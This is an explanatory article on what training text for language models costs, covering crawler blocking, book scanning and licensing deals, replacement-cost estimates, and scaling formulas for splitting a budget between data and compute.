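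Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, came from domains that had barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. Yet the share of FineWeb text that passed the educational filter averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% after. That share is a poor measure of particular losses, such as recent news. Old crawls remain available after a site blocks new ones, so blocking mainly restricts access to new text and mainly affects companies that didn't collect their own copies in time.

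### From requests to payment

Site owners can enforce limits on crawling by refusing a crawler's connection. Many leave this to Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025).

A year later, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would, by default, block crawlers that collect training text from pages with advertisements on all newly added domains, while still admitting search crawlers. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* adds that existing free accounts would switch too unless their owners opted out. A crawler used for both search and training, such as Google's, would count as a training crawler,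 which puts pressure on search companies to use separate crawlers.

Cloudflare found that OpenAI's training crawler reached 28.97% of Cloudflare customers' sites, down from 35.46% a year earlier, even though the crawler made many more requests. Cloudflare links the fall to more customers blocking the crawler, though OpenAI may also have chosen to visit fewer sites.

Under Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, a site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. The crawler requests and accepts the price in the headers of an ordinary web request, and Cloudflare confirms the charge when it delivers the page. This raises v in the cost formula, because pages that were free now have a price. It also lowers F, because a developer can buy from thousands of small sites without negotiating with each. Large publishers can still make their own deals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the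 *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'.

Machine-readable licences would let any crawler read the conditions. Cloudflare's version adds a line to robots.txt that says separately whether pages may be used for search and for training, and Mehri and colleagues found such a line on 4.6% of their startup sites. *terms.txt* (2026) argues that robots.txt can express a preference but can't serve as a licence, and proposes a separate file for consent and compensation. Either approach still needs a way to make crawlers comply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But *terms.txt* recounts Cloudflare's evidence from August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared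 crawler.

### New text that people didn't write

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a growing share of new text on the web has come from language models. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a companion article to the dataset, tracked phrases common in ChatGPT's output, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", across web crawls and found that they became much more common after the release. This method can detect a trend but can't measure how much text is machine-written, because people use the same phrases and editors can easily remove them.

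The stable educational scores don't settle the matter either. A classifier that rewards clear explanations may score a fluent chatbot page highly, so the rise from 8.3% to 9.7% could partly reflect machine-written text. Extracting text from human documents can also introduce machine-written text. The image-reading model used for FinePDFs sometimes produced paragraphs of plausible prose from blank or purely graphic pages. This affected about 0.1% of pages, and removing the invented text required another model.

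A developer who wants only human writing can use crawls from before late 2022, but most developers already have. Newer text needs screening, which adds to v. Screening is also imperfect, so it lets through some machine-written pages and discards some human ones. Whether machine-written text harms training is a separate question.

People may also be writing less of some kinds of text. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, has long been a source of code with explanations. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the number of new questions that month was 99% below its 2014 peak.

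ChatGPT can't have caused all of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Many newcomers also found the site unwelcoming. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts from new users, of which 49% were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. Still, people asked more than 1.3 million questions a year through 2022, so the near-total collapse came later.

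Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites helps to separate the causes of its decline. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. The comparison removes trends that all the sites shared, but it can't rule out a change peculiar to Stack Overflow in the same months. It also understates the effect if users of the other sites turned to ChatGPT too. Six months of data can't show how much each cause contributed to the much larger fall since then.

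A count of posts is also a poor measure of lost training value, because many routine questions repeat old ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research suggesting that the routine questions are the ones moving to AI tools, which may leave the site smaller but more specialised. The lost volume is negligible, since 1.3 million questions a year, assuming 1,000 tokens for each question and its answers, come to 1.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of FineWeb. But the loss harms coverage of new programming languages and tools, for which no older answers exist.

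Programmers now ask chatbots many of those questions. A chatbot's operator can keep the conversations and, if its terms and the law allow, train on them. Other AI developers can't crawl these conversations, so to get similar text they must attract their own users or pay people to write it.

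## What does text cost when it is scraped, bought, licensed or written to order?

Sellers price text by the word, by the book or by the year, and many deals have no published price. Converting prices to dollars per million tokens makes them comparable. A million tokens is about 800,000 words, so the conversion is easy when a seller charges by the word. But publishers and platforms rarely disclose how much text a licence covers, so a price per token for those deals depends on a guess about the size of the archive and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

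### Scraping and processing

A developer who uses Common Crawl's archive pays only to turn the pages into a usable dataset. A deliberately expensive method gives a rough ceiling for the computing cost. Suppose a language model reads every page and decides whether to keep it. According to *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Groq, a company that runs models for paying customers, charged $0.05 per million tokens in July 2026 for an 8-billion-parameter model to read text. If the developer keeps 9% of the text, about the share of FineWeb that passed the educational filter, the model has to read eleven tokens for each one kept:

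$0.05 / 0.09 ≈ $0.56 per million tokens

Most filters are far smaller than this model and cost less to run. Staff may cost as much as the computing. A hypothetical team with a $5 million budget would add $0.33 per million tokens if it produced 15 trillion tokens, but $50 per million if it produced 100 billion.

Extracting text from scanned pages is also cheap once the scans exist. The Harvard library books average about 614 tokens a page, so a million tokens fill about 1,630 pages. The image-reading model that Hugging Face used on PDFs would process those pages in five and a half minutes on one H100 chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions put the chip's rental price at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. At that price, extracting a million tokens costs about $0.25.

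### Buying and scanning books

The best record of a developer buying text in bulk comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors against the developer of the Claude models. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries for free. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and approached distributors and retailers instead.

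Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages to size, scanned each book into a PDF with machine-readable text and threw away the paper.

The *Washington Post*, excerpted by infoDOCKET (2026), found in newly unsealed filings that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year to buy millions of books and slice off their spines. Harici reports that the final number of books and the total cost are blacked out in the court documents. Literary Hub quotes one proposal for a contractor to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

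If the company paid $20–90 million for two to five million books, each book cost between $4 and $45. A modern book of 80,000 words has about 100,000 tokens, so the range is $40 to $450 per million tokens. A reasonable working figure is $10 a book, or $100 per million tokens, though it is unclear from the newspaper's wording whether the total includes scanning.

The cost per useful token was higher, because some of the purchased books duplicated pirated ones and the two training mixes known to include scanned books each used only a fraction of them. But Anthropic planned to keep the files forever, so it could spread the cost over many models. The court record indicates that Anthropic came to see books as the most cost-effective route to a world-class model. Without them, it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and energy for extra training.

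The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, since each scan replaced the paper copy. But he held that the company had no right to build its library from pirated copies. That August, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, which implies around 500,000 works. At 100,000 tokens a book, the payment works out at $30,000 per million tokens, 300 times the cost of buying and scanning. But the settlement paid for past copying and isn't a licence price, as Lee (2026) also warns in *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*. Its size reflects what Anthropic stood to lose in court, where the maximum penalty was $150,000 a book (Willison, 2025).

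### Licences

The clearest price for a training licence comes from a deal between the publisher HarperCollins and Microsoft. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) gives it as $5,000 a title, split equally between publisher and author. That is $50,000 per million tokens, or 500 times the cost of a scanned second-hand copy. The licence lasts three years and covers only nonfiction books whose authors opt in, according to *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*.

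Microsoft signed before the *Bartz* ruling, when the legal risk of scanning was harder to judge. A licence still offers more certainty, because one district court's decision doesn't bind other courts in the US or abroad. But a developer confident in that ruling has little reason to license a book for $5,000 when it can buy a copy for $10 and scan it.

Ordinary text is cheaper. In a 2024 Reuters story carried by StratNews Global, Daniela Braga, chief executive of the data seller Defined.ai, said the market rate was $0.001 a word. That comes to $800 per million tokens. The rate is one seller's figure and may not hold for very large orders.

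The largest licences charge for access by the year. Quartz (2026) reports that Google pays Reddit, the discussion site, about $60 million a year. If Reddit's archive holds a trillion tokens, or about 17 billion posts and comments averaging 60 tokens each, Google pays $60 per million tokens for each year of access. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, is worth more than $250 million over five years, some of it in credits for OpenAI's services. If News Corp's archive has 20 million articles averaging 1,000 tokens each, OpenAI pays about $2,500 per million tokens a year.

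The price per token would be much higher for a buyer that already had the archive and mainly wanted new articles. If News Corp published 500,000 articles a year, $50 million would buy 500 million new tokens, at $100,000 per million tokens.

Most deals also cover uses other than training, such as displaying articles or consulting them to answer a user's question. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Meta may retrieve new information for its users and train on other material, such as story archives. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much of the fee is for each use. Dividing the whole payment by the number of tokens in the archive therefore overstates the price of training text.

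Other recent deals make a price per token even harder to calculate. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the magazine publisher signed a multi-year agreement, but doesn't give the amount. It also quotes an executive at another publisher, People Inc., who calls its contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", so Meta pays nothing extra for one more article. By contrast, Reach, a British newspaper group, has a usage-based deal with Amazon, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026).

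Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence in November 2026. The licence pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses in its answers and whether the product credits them. Around the same time, Anthropic signed its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, links Anthropic's change of approach to election night, when readers want results that aren't in any archive.

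Rob Kelly tracks 99 AI licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the emphasis in only 40–50%. Growth in licensing income is therefore weak evidence that training text is becoming more expensive. Reddit, for example, earned $43 million from data licensing in the second quarter of 2026, up 24% in a year, according to figures Lee collected, but the total doesn't separate training from other uses.

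Licence prices vary so much partly because buyers can't inspect the text before they pay for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a developer has to read a dataset to judge its quality, but anyone who can read it can also copy it. The value of the text also depends on what data the buyer already has. Because copying doesn't use text up, a publisher can sell the same archive several times, as News Corp has done.

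Writers have little influence on the price. Of 24 large deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 17 paid nothing to the people who created the material. *Le Monde*'s journalists, by contrast, receive 25% of the revenue, a share they won through their union. If readers and advertisers have already covered the cost of an article, its publisher can profit from almost any licence fee, even one far below the cost of writing the article again.

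### Writing it to order

Kandpal and Raffel based their estimates of that replacement cost on two assumptions: that people write 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought, and that they earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. One hour then produces 1,800 words, so the cost per million tokens is

$3.85 / 1,800 × 800,000 ≈ $1,710

A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $26 billion. Writing it would take 6.7 billion hours, or more than three million people typing full time for a year.

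Both assumptions are deliberate underestimates. At these rates, a 300,000-word textbook would cost $642 and the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The publisher actually spent $32 million on the encyclopaedia's 15th edition, excluding printing. That is almost 400 times as much, or $640,000 per million tokens. Skilled writing is still expensive. An expert who is paid $100 an hour and writes 500 words an hour costs $160,000 per million tokens.

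Kandpal and Raffel calculated the cost of training from hardware, energy and, for some models, staff pay. In their summary, data costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, but this range doesn't cover every model. The data for GPT-4 would have cost 300 times as much as the training run, and the data for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained unusually cheaply, 6,000 times as much. They also compared data costs with annual revenue at ten companies and found that replacing the dataset would cost eight of them more than 10% of a year's revenue, including three for which it would cost more than the full year's revenue.

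The estimate measures replacement cost, not market value. It values every word equally, although no developer would pay people to retype advertisements or discussion threads that add nothing to a model. It also counts repeated text as if someone had to write each copy. Kandpal and Raffel chose this measure because they wanted to know what developers owe the creators, not the most a buyer would pay. They add that developers increasingly select educational text, which costs far more to write than the estimate assumes. This reasonably supports $1,710 as a low estimate of the labour in good text, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay that much.

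Defined.ai's rate of $800, about half the replacement cost, is closer to a market price. But developers can get most text free, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that public datasets hold down what private sellers can charge. If the rules changed and developers had to pay for web pages too, licensed text might well cost more.

Developers may also owe nothing for learning from text. Kandpal and Raffel give the example of an engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes the company's software faster and earns a promotion. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. Their main reply is that developers use the work without consent, in commercial products that can compete with its writers. The engineer, by contrast, doesn't put the blogger out of work. The *Bartz* ruling supports the developers on the law, at least for lawfully acquired books, but a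 legal use can still leave a moral case for payment.

There is also a practical objection that only the richest developers could train large models if all of them had to pay for text, and Kandpal and Raffel's own comparison with company revenues supports this. They suggest royalties, which would spread the cost over a model's life and let writers earn more if it succeeds. Dividing the royalties would require working out how much each document contributed. Measuring this exactly means retraining the model without the document, and approximations that need less computation may be too inaccurate to determine anyone's pay.

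### How text compares with compute

A price per FLOP requires both the rental price of a chip and the amount of training it does in an hour. The Olmo 3 run described earlier gives the second number. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens needs 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10¹², or about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The stages before post-training took about 1.16 million chip-hours on H100s, so each chip did around 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $2.74 an hour, compute costs

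$2.74 / 10¹⁸ ≈ $2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per FLOP

The median advertised price in the same week was higher, at $3.53 an hour, which gives $3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per FLOP. Another estimate supports the lower figure. *The Token Tax* (2025) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $105 million. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cost was about $2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ per FLOP. The same calculation gives about $6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the older Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens for $5 million.

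*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of compute halves about every two years. If text prices stayed the same, text would become twice as expensive relative to compute every two years. But chip rents don't fall steadily. The October price of an H100 was above the $2 an hour that the Olmo team had assumed a year earlier. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, it would have to do about 3.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 to match the H100's October cost per FLOP.

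Since training takes six operations per parameter per token, one pass over a million tokens costs about 1.6 cents per billion parameters. That is $0.13 for a model with 8 billion parameters, $1.15 for 70 billion and $16 for a trillion. The table compares the cost of obtaining text in each way with the cost of one pass by the 70-billion-parameter model. It uses the sizes assumed above for the books and licensed archives.

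| Text | Calculation | Cost per million tokens | Multiple of the cost of one training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scans, read by a model | 1,630 pages at 18,000 pages and $2.74 an hour | $0.25 | 0.2 |
| Web pages, 9% kept | $0.05 ÷ 0.09 | $0.56 | 0.5 |
| Reddit–Google licence, one year | $60 million ÷ 1 trillion tokens | $60 | 50 |
| Second-hand books, bought and scanned | $10 ÷ 100,000 tokens | $100 | 90 |
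| Defined.ai's market rate | $0.001 × 800,000 words | $800 | 700 |
| Text typed at the minimum wage | $3.85 ÷ 1,800 × 800,000 words | $1,710 | 1,500 |
| News Corp–OpenAI licence, one year | $50 million ÷ 20 billion tokens | $2,500 | 2,200 |
| Anthropic settlement (not a licence) | $3,000 ÷ 100,000 tokens | $30,000 | 26,000 |
| HarperCollins–Microsoft licence, three years | $5,000 ÷ 100,000 tokens | $50,000 | 43,000 |
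| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, written from scratch | $32 million ÷ 50 million tokens | $640,000 | 560,000 |

Web text is the only large source in the table that costs less to obtain than to train on. Preparing 15 trillion tokens of it would cost about $8 million, excluding staff, while one training pass over them would cost $17 million. Every licence costs far more than a training pass over the text it covers, even if the assumed archive sizes are wrong by a factor of ten.

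The table also explains much of the spread in Kandpal and Raffel's ratios. The cost of writing a dataset and the cost of one pass over it both grow in proportion to its size, so the ratio between them depends mainly on the size of the model. It is about 1,500 for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 100 for one with a trillion. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which is one reason its ratio was so high.

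A small amount of purchased text can make up most of the cost of a dataset. If a dataset is 99% filtered web pages and 1% scanned books, the average cost is about $1.55 per million tokens, and the books account for nearly two-thirds of that. A developer can reuse the books in later models without buying them again, but it pays for compute on every pass. Ten passes by the 70-billion-parameter model would cost $11.50 per million tokens, far less than the $100 that the books cost.

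The price ratio is the price of one unique token divided by the price of one FLOP, and it allows the same comparison without choosing a model. It is about 2 × 10¹¹ for filtered web text and 3.6 × 10¹³ for scanned books. A token costs more to obtain than to train on once when this ratio exceeds 6N, where N is the model's number of parameters. For scanned books, this is true of any model with fewer than about 6 trillion parameters.

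## How should a fixed budget be divided between data and compute?

Hoffmann and colleagues divided a compute budget between model size and text, without assigning a price to the text. In 2025, Kandpal and Raffel suggested that researchers look for "price-optimal" models instead, by dividing a fixed sum of money between text and training. This requires a price for each, and a formula that distinguishes new text from repeated text.

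From here on, D is the number of unique tokens the developer pays for, and T is the total number the model trains on, including repeats. If p_D is the price of a unique token and p_C the price of a FLOP, the developer's problem is to

minimise L(N, D, T) subject to p_D × D + p_C × 6NT ≤ budget

### If the model reads everything once

With a single pass, T equals D. Each token then costs p_D to obtain and 6N × p_C to train on, so text takes a share η/(η + 6N) of the budget, where η is the price ratio p_D/p_C. Minimising the Chinchilla formula under this budget gives

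αA/N^α = (compute's share of the budget) × βB/D^β

If text is free, compute's share is 1 and this is the ordinary Chinchilla condition. If text costs money, the right-hand side shrinks, and the developer restores the balance by training a larger model on less text.

Chinchilla's training run would cost about $1.6 million at October 2026 chip rental prices. If text is free, the best use of that sum under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants is to train a model of about 74 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. If text costs $1 per million tokens, the best model for the same budget has about 108 billion parameters and trains on 580 billion tokens, or 5 per parameter, with text taking 36% of the money.

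But the developer can make more than one pass over the data. Training on an old token again costs only the compute, while training on a new token costs the compute plus the token's price. To compare the two, the formula has to treat D and T separately.

### Bryant and Liu's formula

Bryant and Liu propose

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

The three parts of h are three reasons for a model to fall short:

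- **Undercapacity**, a/N^α, is the penalty for a model that is too small.
- **Undertraining**, b/T^β, is the penalty for too little training. It shrinks with every token the model trains on, new or repeated.
- **Overfitting**, cN^γ/D^δ, is the penalty described earlier for a model that is too large for its unique text. Longer training doesn't change it.

L is the lowest loss on unseen text reached at any point in the run, so the formula assumes that the developer stops training before further repetition makes the model worse.

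L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is ln(50,257), or about 10.8. Because h/(1 + h) lies between 0 and 1, the predicted loss stays between E and L₀, whereas the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula grows without limit as the amount of training text approaches zero. For a well-trained model, h is around 0.05, so the bound makes little difference. If such a model is also trained on each piece of text only once and overfitting is negligible, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

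Bryant and Liu tested their formula on nine sets of training runs. They produced four themselves, with models that classified handwritten digits, classified photographs, predicted flow through a porous material, and wrote simple children's stories. The other five came from published research on language models. They tested each set twice, holding back the runs with the most compute in one test and those with the most unique data in the other, usually about a tenth of the total. They fitted their formula and five rivals to the remaining runs, then used each to predict the results of the runs they had held back. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, typically by a factor of 1.5.

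Only two of the nine sets bear directly on the question for a developer who is short of text, because only they involve language models that repeat their text many times. One is the children's stories, and the other is a collection of runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, some of which made thousands of passes over the same text. Bryant and Liu's formula was the most accurate in three of the four comparisons on these sets. In the fourth, which tested predictions for the story models trained with the most compute, its typical error was about 18%, against 8% for the best rival.

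In the other four published sets, the models were trained on each piece of text only once, so T and D are equal and the fit can't separate the effects of undertraining and overfitting. When Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla runs, the 95% intervals were 0 to 2.5 for γ and 0.08 to 5.1 for δ. The formula's success on those sets is good evidence that it works with fresh text, but weak evidence about what a developer should do when fresh text is expensive.

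### Where the last dollar should go

A developer divides a fixed budget best when the last dollar spent on unique text, longer training or a larger model would lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, the developer could lower the loss further by moving money from the less effective use to the more effective one.

This gives a simple rule. Adding 1% to the unique text costs 1% of the data bill and cuts the overfitting term by δ%. Adding 1% to the training tokens costs 1% of the compute bill and cuts the undertraining term by β%. Setting the gains per dollar equal gives

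data spending / compute spending = (δ × overfitting term) / (β × undertraining term)

Making a model 1% larger adds 1% to the compute bill. It reduces undercapacity by α% but increases overfitting by γ%, so expensive text makes large models less attractive. Bryant and Liu show that there is exactly one best way to divide a fixed budget between data and compute, which is also the cheapest way to reach the loss it achieves.

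They illustrate the result with the exponents from the 2022 Chinchilla paper and a fixed total budget:

| Price ratio η (their label) | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Loss | Data's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free text) | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ (web tokens) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
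| 10¹³ (expert work or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

In the third row, the overfitting term is about 0.011 and the undertraining term is about 0.024. With δ = 1 and β = 0.28, the rule gives 0.011/(0.28 × 0.024), or about 1.6 dollars of data for each dollar of compute. This matches the 63% in the table apart from rounding.

The first row has 62 tokens per parameter instead of about 20 because it uses the inaccurate constants printed in 2022. Its loss also seems to come from the Chinchilla formula without the bound. With the bound, the loss would be about 2.12, so paying for web text does raise it slightly.

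As text gets more expensive, the best model size in this table falls to a twenty-fifth of its original value, whereas it rose in the one-pass calculation. The results differ because the one-pass calculation uses the Chinchilla formula, which has no overfitting term, so a larger model can always safely substitute for missing text. Whether a developer facing high text prices should train a larger or a smaller model therefore depends on how strong overfitting is at that scale.

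### How far to trust the table

Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants (c = 2,000, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1) so that the term would matter for language models. They didn't estimate them from data. Their own fit to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs gives γ = 0.79 and δ = 0.85, and it raises β from 0.28 to 0.93. Solving the same problem with the fitted constants gives quite different advice:

| Total budget, in FLOP | Price ratio | Chosen constants: data's share and passes | Fitted constants: data's share and passes |
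|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10¹² | 63%, 80 passes | 86%, 9 passes |
| 10²² | 10¹³ | 86%, 1,250 passes | 95%, about 130 passes |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹² | 14%, about 10 passes | 45%, 1 pass |

Under both sets of constants, the share of the budget spent on data rises with the price of data, but the recommended number of passes over the text differs greatly. A β of 0.93 means that the benefit of longer training runs out quickly, so the developer should buy more text and go over it fewer times. The advice to make 80 or 1,250 passes comes largely from combining a β estimated on fresh text with an overfitting term that nobody estimated.

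The last row matters because Bryant and Liu's budget is worth only 10²² FLOP, or about $27,000 at October's rents, and Olmo 3's larger model took over a hundred times as much compute. With the chosen constants, a thousandfold larger budget cuts data's share from 63% to 14%, because the overfitting term shrinks much faster with extra text than the undertraining term does with extra training. The fitted constants give 45%, but this requires a model of about 200 billion parameters, more than twenty times larger than any in the data. It also requires the condition that D can't exceed T, because otherwise the formula would allocate money to text that the model never trains on.

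Qin and colleagues measured a similar trade-off experimentally for a model of 30 million parameters, without putting a price on text. When they started with little text and little compute, the loss fell fastest if they used more compute on the text they had. Later it was best to increase both in equal proportion, and after that most of the gain came from fresh text. This conflicts with the chosen constants, under which data's share falls as the budget grows. But they held the model's size fixed, and a developer with more money would normally enlarge it.

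The table's labels also understate real prices. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ratio of 10¹² means $1 per million tokens and 10¹³ means $10. At October's rents, those prices rise to $2.70 and $27. Defined.ai's rate of $800 per million tokens is about 300 times the $2.70 "licensed" price, and the HarperCollins licence costs about 18,000 times that price. At $5,000 a title, Bryant and Liu's whole budget would buy five books. Scanned second-hand books, at a ratio of 3.6 × 10¹³, cost more than the table's "expert" data.

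The price of compute also varies with model size. Bryant and Liu note that developers pay for chip-hours, and that small models can't keep a large cluster busy, while large ones lose time to communication between chips.

### Text the developer already has

The table assumes that a developer starts with no text and buys all of it at one price. In an appendix, Bryant and Liu instead assume that the developer already owns some text and pays only for additions. If it owns less than the best amount, it should buy the difference. Otherwise, it should spend the whole budget on compute.

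Under this version, whether to buy books depends on the constants. Suppose a developer has a budget of $27 million and 4 trillion distinct tokens of web text, and can buy books at $100 per million tokens. With the chosen constants, a dollar of compute lowers the loss more than 200 times as much as a dollar of books, so the developer should buy none. With the fitted constants, a dollar of books lowers the loss about five times as much as a dollar of compute, but that result assumes a model of about 270 billion parameters, far larger than any in the data.

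Neither answer shows whether Anthropic was right to spend tens of millions of dollars on books while it had plenty of web text, because the formula treats all tokens as interchangeable. The argument for buying books is that they are better than web pages or cover things that web pages don't. To decide on such a purchase, a developer would need a formula with a separate term for each kind of text, with constants estimated from experiments on that text.

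### Spreading the cost over many models

The budget also assigns the full price of the text to a single training run, although training doesn't use text up. Economists call such goods nonrival. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) give medical records and driving data as examples, since many firms can use them at the same time. In *Consumers Should Own Their Data*, an essay for a wider audience, they compare data to the essay itself, which any number of people can read without using it up.

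A company can lower the effective price of text by reusing it. If it trains K models of similar size on the same text, each bears 1/K of the cost, so the price ratio for each model falls from η to η/K. For example, if ten models share a dataset with a price ratio of 10¹³, the 10¹² row of Bryant and Liu's table applies to each. Data's share of each model's budget falls from 86% to 63%, the best amount of unique text rises from 860 million to 6.3 billion tokens, and the loss falls from 2.66 to 2.30. Small experimental models also count towards K, but they add little because they use little of the total budget.

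A developer can spread the cost of text over more models if it can use the text for longer. It can keep scanned books indefinitely, so a $10 book costs $1 per model after ten models. Under the three-year HarperCollins licence, a developer that trains two large models a year could use each title for six models, which reduces the cost per model from $50,000 to about $8,300 per million tokens. Kandpal and Raffel cite a six-year agreement between OpenAI and the image library Shutterstock, which leaves more time to recover the cost. A developer that pays an annual access fee has to recover it within the year, unless the contract lets it keep training on what it has already received.

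Nonrivalry matters even more across companies. If ten developers each buy and scan the same million books at $10 a copy, they spend $100 million on text that one set of scans could supply for $10 million. Public datasets such as FineWeb avoid this duplication for web pages. Copyright makes duplication hard to avoid for modern books, and the *Bartz* ruling covered a company scanning its own purchases for its own use.

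Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because they fear that rivals will use it to displace them, even when wider use would benefit society. They propose giving consumers the property rights to their data, so that people can weigh their privacy against the income from selling it to many firms. The argument applies only partly to published text, where privacy is a smaller concern and authors often don't hold the rights. But it does suggest that exclusive licences are wasteful, since they stop other developers from using text that could be supplied to them at no extra cost.

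### Paying to run the model

A model that answers S tokens' worth of requests over its lifetime costs a further 2NS FLOP, which changes the budget to

p_D × D + p_C × (6NT + 2NS) ≤ budget

Once users have received three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, serving has cost as much as training. Each extra parameter then costs twice as much as in Bryant and Liu's problem, while extra text and extra training cost the same, which strengthens the case for overtraining.

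Sardana and colleagues made that argument for developers who are "data rich" but short of compute, so they treat all the additional training tokens as fresh and free. If fresh text is expensive, a developer can still train the smaller model for longer by repeating text, but it may not match the larger one, because repeated tokens improve a model less than fresh ones.

High serving costs and high text prices can also have opposite effects on the best model size. In the one-pass calculation, the best model is larger when text is expensive but smaller when the model will be heavily used. With a strong overfitting term, both make the best model smaller.

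### Should the budget be fixed at all?

A company can also decide how much to spend in total. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses its model size, training text and sales to maximize profit. The monopolist pays for training and serving, but gets text free up to a limit.

Hao and Merrill first use the 2022 Chinchilla formula to calculate how easily text and parameters can replace each other. They find an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76. A value below 1 means the two are complements, so a developer gains most by increasing both together. They then simplify by treating text and parameters as perfect complements, like left and right shoes, so that the model's quality depends only on whichever is scarcer.

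When text is the scarce input, its quantity determines the best model size. If the exponents for text and parameters are similar, doubling the text justifies doubling the model size and quadrupling the compute. More text therefore raises the sum worth spending on chips. Cheaper chips lower that sum, because the developer needs the same number of FLOP and pays less for them. Hao and Merrill conclude that if developers are now short of text, fivefold annual growth in training compute is more than a profit-maximising company would choose.

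This conclusion depends heavily on treating text and compute as perfect complements. Under that assumption, a developer who has run out of text gains nothing from training on the same text again or from using a larger model, but in practice both help. The assumption of a monopoly also matters, since a company with rivals may spend more to avoid falling behind. Still, the analysis shows that the budget itself may change. If text becomes more expensive, a developer may spend less on chips and accept a weaker model, instead of only dividing the same sum differently.

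### A larger model or more examples?

In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) ask a similar question about models that search for documents. These models turn queries and passages into lists of numbers, so that a query's list is close to those of the passages that answer it. Developers usually start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it on pairs of queries and relevant passages. Good pairs are scarce, so developers train on the same ones many times.

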